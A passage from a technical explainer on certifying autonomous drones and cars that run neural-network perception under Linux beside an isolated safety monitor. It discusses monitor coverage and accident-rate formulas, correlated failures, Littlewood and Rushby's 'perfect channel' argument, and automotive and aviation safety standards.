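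A drone would have the same flaw if its monitor ignored the range finder whenever Linux's heartbeat looked normal. Littlewood and Rushby recommend taking a monitor's rules from the safety case rather than from the software's written requirements. Critical software usually meets its requirements, and the mistakes are often in the requirements. On the A340, a check on how fuel was distributed between the tanks could have raised the alarm much earlier.

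The other incident was a false alarm. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when the aircraft rolled faster than 40 degrees per second. The roll rates were real, but a monitor treated rates that high as implausible and flagged a data bus failure. This triggered an automatic reset that temporarily blanked the pilots' instrument displays during the recovery. A drone's monitor could make the same mistake in a strong gust if it treated fast rotation as a sensor fault.

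### Recovery

Whether an alarm comes in time depends on how much space the fallback needs, and it needs more on a slippery floor. The hypervisor can keep Linux from blocking the brake command, but it cannot affect the tyres' grip. Evidence that the machine can recover has to come from a model of the machine, tests that try to prove the model wrong, and a list of the conditions in which both are valid.

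### Which claims isolation supports

| Claim | Does isolation support it? | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| A crash in Linux does not spread to the safe domain | Yes | A working hypervisor, and no dependence on Linux for clocks, power or start-up |
| The safe domain's memory stays intact | Yes | Access controls on every device and processor that can write to memory |
| Linux cannot operate the actuators directly | Yes | Control of the actuators' clock, reset and pins |
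| Linux can delay the safe domain only by a known amount | Partly | Limits on memory traffic, and timing analysis |
| The network perceives the scene correctly | No | Evidence about the network |
| The monitor detects plausible but wrong reports | No | A sensor that the network's errors do not affect |
| The fallback brings the machine to safety | No | A validated model and physical tests |
| The machine keeps doing its job | No | Few false alarms and a reliable network |
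| The machine stays safe if a shared sensor fails | No | A second sensor, or a fallback that works without one |
| The machine stays safe if the shared chip or power supply fails | No | A separate chip and power supply, or a machine that is safe without power |

A machine can be safe without being available. A drone that lands every two minutes because of false alarms may never hurt anyone, but it would be of little use. Isolation improves availability in one respect, because the drone can stay in the air while Linux restarts.

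### How many errors get past the monitor

A simple formula shows how good the monitor and the fallback have to be. Let λ be the number of dangerous errors the network makes per hour, meaning errors that would cause an accident if nothing intervened. Let c be the share of those errors that the monitor catches in time, and f the probability that the fallback fails after a correct switch. The accident rate is then:

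λ[(1 − c) + c·f]

The term 1 − c covers errors the monitor misses, and c·f covers errors it catches but the fallback cannot handle. The table applies the formula to a fleet of 1,000 drones that each fly 500 hours a year.

| λ per hour | c | f | Accidents per hour | Accidents in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99% | 0 | 10⁻⁵ | 5 a year |
| 0.001 | 99.999% | 0 | 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 200 years |
| 0.001 | 99.999% | 0.1% | 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 2 years |
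| 0.1 | 99% | 0 | 10⁻³ | 500 a year |

If the network makes one dangerous error every 1,000 hours, a monitor that catches 99% of them still allows five accidents a year. To reduce the rate to 10⁻⁸ per hour, the monitor must catch 99.999%. For comparison, that rate is the ISO 26262 target for random hardware failures at its strictest level. Monitors that only watch the network fall far short of this, having missed between 5% and 80% of errors in the published tests.

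If the fallback fails once in 1,000 switches, the result is about 100 times worse than 10⁻⁸, and improving the monitor further would barely help.

Testing alone can hardly establish that the monitor catches 99.999% of dangerous errors. By the 3/n rule, the monitor would have to catch 300,000 independent dangerous errors without missing one. At 0.001 errors per hour, collecting that many in normal flight would take 300 million hours. Engineers can inject errors instead, but then they have to show that the injected errors resemble the real ones.

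The formula leaves out accidents that the safety mechanism causes. If the monitor raises a false alarm every 10 hours and one unnecessary switch in 10,000 causes an accident, false alarms add 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour, as much as the missed errors in the first row. The formula also leaves out failures that stop both domains. If the shared chip or its power supply fails once in a million hours and the drone then falls, the accident rate cannot be lower than 10⁻⁶ per hour, however good the monitor is.

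The formula also assumes that errors are accidental. An attacker on Linux looks for the commands the monitor misses and sends only those, so the share of errors the monitor caught in ordinary tests no longer applies. To claim protection against an attacker, the builders need to prove that the monitor blocks every dangerous command of a given kind.

### When the network and the monitor fail together

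The value of c has to come from the situations in which the network fails. A monitor can catch 99% of all hazards and still miss most of the hazards that the network misses, because some situations are difficult for both.

The next table gives an invented example in which 1% of hazards occur in fog and, within each type of weather, the network's misses are independent of the monitor's.

| Weather | Share of hazards | Network misses | Monitor misses | Both miss |
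|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 99% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Fog | 1% | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| All | 100% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.45% |

Multiplying the overall miss rates, 0.6% for the network and 1.0% for the monitor, gives an estimate of 0.006% for the hazards that both miss. The true figure is 0.45%, about 75 times higher, because the monitor catches only 25% of the hazards that the network misses. The correct value of c is therefore 25%, even though the monitor catches 99% of hazards overall.

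Littlewood and Rushby describe the same effect in software. If two channels each fail on one demand in 1,000, it is wrong to claim that both fail on only one in a million. The probability that both fail is:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + covariance

The covariance measures how strongly the two channels tend to fail on the same demands. In the fog example, it accounts for nearly all of the 0.45%. Designers rarely know the covariance and cannot easily estimate it.

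Shared equipment can make the dependence complete. If the network and the monitor use the same LiDAR and its lens is dirty, both may report an empty road. Shared processing has the same effect. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, which resulted from a poor algorithm for removing spikes from sensor data. That software had no diverse backup.

### A channel that may be perfect

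Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by asking how likely the simpler channel is to have no design faults. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, which has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, and its developers had to show that it fails on no more than one demand in 1,000. The other is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

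"Perfect" here means that the channel will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it runs. Let pA be the probability that the complex channel fails on a given demand, and pB the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. The argument has three steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail, which requires the simple channel to be imperfect.
2. As a worst case, assume that an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex one does.
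3. Whether the simple channel contains a fault does not depend on which demand comes next, so the two probabilities can be multiplied.

The probability of system failure is therefore at most pA × pB. Assessors still have to allow for causes that affect both channels, such as a misunderstanding of what the system should do. They add a probability C for these:

C + pA × pB

With C = 10⁻⁵, pA = 10⁻³ and pB = 10⁻², the total C + pA × pB is 2 × 10⁻⁵. If better engineering reduces pA and pB to 10⁻⁴ each, their product falls to 10⁻⁸, but the total stays just above 10⁻⁵, almost all of it from shared causes. British assessors often reject claims below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ because some doubt about shared causes always remains.

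For a monitor that watches a working system continuously, Littlewood and Rushby use rates:

failure rate ≤ M + F × P

M is the rate of failures due to sensors and other mechanisms that the system and its monitor share, F is the system's failure rate, and P is the probability that the monitor is imperfect. For a drone with F = 0.001 per hour and P = 0.001, F × P is 10⁻⁶ per hour. This looks ten times better than the 10⁻⁵ per hour from a monitor that catches 99% of errors.

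The comparison is misleading, because perfection concerns only whether the monitor applies its rule correctly. Suppose the rule is to stop when the range finder reads less than 3 metres plus the stopping distance. Even if the code applies this rule perfectly, the drone can still hit a glass door that the sensor does not detect. Littlewood and Rushby accept this limit. How well a rule matches the real hazard varies from case to case, so engineers have to measure it as a reliability. For perception, the argument must again account for c and its dependence on the network's failures.

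Their method therefore works best where a proof connects the rule to the physical hazard. Perception Simplex comes close to this in clear weather, because one can work out from geometry which obstacles its LiDAR detector is certain to find. In a follow-up paper, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues relaxed the requirement of perfection to "quasi-perfection", a failure probability so small that it makes no practical difference.

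### Standards for cars

Several standards divide the problem by the cause of the danger:

| Event | Main standard | What isolation contributes |
|---|---|---|
| A bug in Linux threatens to overwrite the monitor's memory | ISO 26262 | Prevents the damage |
| The network works as designed but misses a parked lorry | ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Nothing |
| A working range finder cannot detect a glass wall | ISO 21448 | Nothing |
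| An attacker on Linux sends false positions | ISO/SAE 21434 (cybersecurity) | Blocks direct access to the brakes, but lets the false positions through |

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions of a car's electronics. It grades safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest level. Software without a safety requirement needs only ordinary quality management, which the standard calls QM. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018) is the part that matters most for this design.

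Freedom from interference means that a failure in one component cannot spread to another and violate a safety requirement. Independence also requires that no single cause can make both components fail. If a broken voltage regulator cuts power to both the Linux domain and the safe domain, both fail even though nothing has spread from Linux to the safe domain. The domains can therefore have freedom from interference without being independent.

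The distinction matters for decomposition, which lets developers split a strict requirement between redundant components with lower ratings. An ASIL D requirement can become two ASIL B requirements, or one ASIL D and one QM requirement. The components must be sufficiently independent, and each must meet the original safety requirement by itself.

The formal way to avoid giving the network a safety rating is to split an ASIL D requirement, such as not hitting a stationary vehicle, into ASIL D and QM. The safe domain would carry the whole ASIL D requirement, and the network would need only ordinary quality management. With a split into two ASIL B requirements, the network would still have to meet a safety rating. The hypervisor helps to show freedom from interference, but the developers still have to analyse the shared power supply, clocks and sensors, and show that the safe domain can prevent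 the collision alone.

ISO is preparing a third edition of ISO 26262. It closed the comment period on a working draft of Part 9 on 3 March 2026. The draft still covers decomposition and dependent failures, and it still excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system works when nothing is broken. ISO opened a 12-week ballot on Part 8, which covers supporting processes, on 14 October 2026. These dates are consistent with UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), which forecast publication in 2027 at the earliest.

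ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers hazards that ISO 26262 leaves out, namely those that arise because a specification is incomplete or a component does not perform well enough. The standard applies when a network misses a lorry in low sun, even if every bit in memory is correct. A second edition reached the working-draft stage in July 2026.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to AI in safety-related vehicle systems. A PAS is a specification that ISO publishes before a full standard exists. ISO/PAS 8800 covers inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors, and its scope includes the trained model itself. Developers can use a monitor as one safety measure, but they also have to consider the data and the model's performance.

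In February 2026, ISO marked the specification for revision. On 7 October it registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions, as a project for a full standard. It has also registered a second part, on general requirements and a safety life cycle for AI. Later parts are to add detail for methods such as machine learning. Companies that build a safety case now should expect the rules for AI to change during the life of the product.

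### Standards for aircraft

Aviation has a longer tradition of separating software on shared computers. ARINC 653 defines partitions, each with its own memory and fixed time windows in a repeating schedule. For example, a monitor could have the first 2 ms of every 10 ms, whatever the other partitions do. On a multicore chip, fixed windows do not prevent interference from other cores.

Under AMC 20-193, the European regulator's guidance on multicore processors, applicants have to identify the interference channels, meaning the shared hardware through which one core can delay another, and limit their effects or show that those effects are acceptable. The slowdown tests for the drone's board would be part of this evidence.

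ASTM F3269, an industry standard, is the closest match to Simplex. It describes how a monitor can switch an aircraft from a complex function to a recovery function that developers have assured by conventional methods. Following the standard gives developers a recognised structure for their argument, but they must still show that the monitor detects the hazard and that the recovery function works.

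Aircraft requirements commonly limit catastrophic failures to 10⁻⁹ per hour. Littlewood and Rushby explain this limit using a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10⁷ hours in total. If each aircraft has 10 systems, each with 10 potentially catastrophic kinds of failure, then each of those 100 kinds must occur less than about 10⁻⁹ times per hour for none to be expected in the fleet's lifetime.

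Monitors can reduce the requirements for the complex software. Aircraft guidelines grade software from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to Level E, where it has no effect on safety. According to Littlewood and Rushby, the guidelines suggest that a Level A system can consist of a Level C main channel and a Level A monitor. The main channel still has to meet the requirements of Level C.

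SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft aviation standard for machine learning that also allows its use only up to Level C. The draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in operation, so it excludes a network that keeps learning during flight. Developers treat the model and its data processing as one unit and must provide evidence about the unit's requirements, data and performance.

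A Level C network under a Level A monitor would seem to fit both sets of rules, but the draft leaves out information security, so it does not help with an attacker on Linux. The committee had planned to publish the draft in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A separate report on reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error, has a target date of June 2027.

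Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the European regulator is moving towards requirements for specific areas of aviation.

### What suppliers sell and what the certificates cover

Car suppliers increasingly sell the chip, the operating system and the driving software together. *Momenta, XHeart pick QNX OS for autonomous driving platform* (Vimal, 2026) describes a package that combines Momenta's driving software, XHeart's X7 chip and QNX's operating system. The announcement describes the operating system as safety-certified. A carmaker should not assume that the certification covers Momenta's software.

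NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Safety* (2025) presents Halos, a broader package of hardware, software, tools and models. It covers the three types of computer used to train the networks, simulate driving and run the software in the car. Simulation and controlled training can provide evidence about perception that a hypervisor cannot. But NVIDIA uses "safety system" as a product description, so a buyer needs to see the certificate for each component.

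Operating systems and hypervisors are often certified as a "safety element out of context", an ISO 26262 category for components developed without knowing which car they will go into. The supplier records its assumptions about the rest of the system in the component's manual, and the carmaker has to check that they hold. If the supplier assumes that an SMMU restricts every device, but the camera interface on the chosen chip bypasses it, the certificate does not support the claim of separation.

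*Certify the Uncertified* lists several older products with such evidence, including Vector's MICROSAR software at ASIL D and the VOSYSmonitor hypervisor at ASIL C. Like the certificates for PikeOS, this evidence does not cover a neural network that a customer later runs in a virtual machine.

Existing driver-assistance systems show the same division between simple monitors and those that depend on good perception. Jackson and colleagues point out that automatic emergency braking can use radar to detect when a vehicle ahead is dangerously close, but may brake too late to prevent a collision. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for safe distances, can intervene more precisely, but it relies on the car's full perception software to locate other road users.

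### Can the network be left out of certification?

Biondi and colleagues argue that, in their design, only the hypervisor and the safe domain need certification, and the neural controllers can be "totally excluded". Developers could then retrain the network every week without repeating the certification.

Certifying the network directly would also be very hard. Jackson and colleagues note that nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like, which is why developers use machine learning. Road tests are not a practical substitute, because showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers would take about 275 million miles without a death, and a change to the software would invalidate the result.

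Jackson and colleagues argue that an ordinary Simplex design does not remove the network from the safety case. If the monitor uses positions that the network supplies, the network is part of the trusted base, whichever virtual machine it runs in. In their view, giving the monitor its own simplified perception does not solve the problem.

Biondi and colleagues left the monitor's design open but suggest a small neural network as one possibility. Detecting a bad command may be much easier than computing a good one, so the network might be small enough to verify completely. This would put a neural network inside the certified part of the system, and nobody has yet shown that the approach works for a car or drone in open surroundings.

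The two positions are compatible if the claim is narrow enough. Consider this one for the tracking drone:

*In clear air, when flying forward at up to 5 m/s, the drone stops at least 3 metres from any stationary obstacle that its range finder can detect, whatever Linux sends.*

At a deceleration of 3 m/s², the drone needs about 4.2 metres to stop, so the range finder has to detect the obstacle from about 7.2 metres, plus the distance the drone covers between two readings. The safe domain also has to enforce the speed limit and block sideways and backward flight. If the builders can prove all this, λ no longer matters for the claim, because the drone would stop even if the network were wrong in every frame.

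The safety case can leave the network out of its argument for this claim, but not for a claim that the drone is safe in a crowded park. People there may walk towards the drone or run in from the side, and a forward-pointing range finder detects only some of them. If the network has to detect the others, its error rate is part of the safety case. The builders then have to provide evidence about the network, add sensors to the safe domain, or restrict where the drone may fly.
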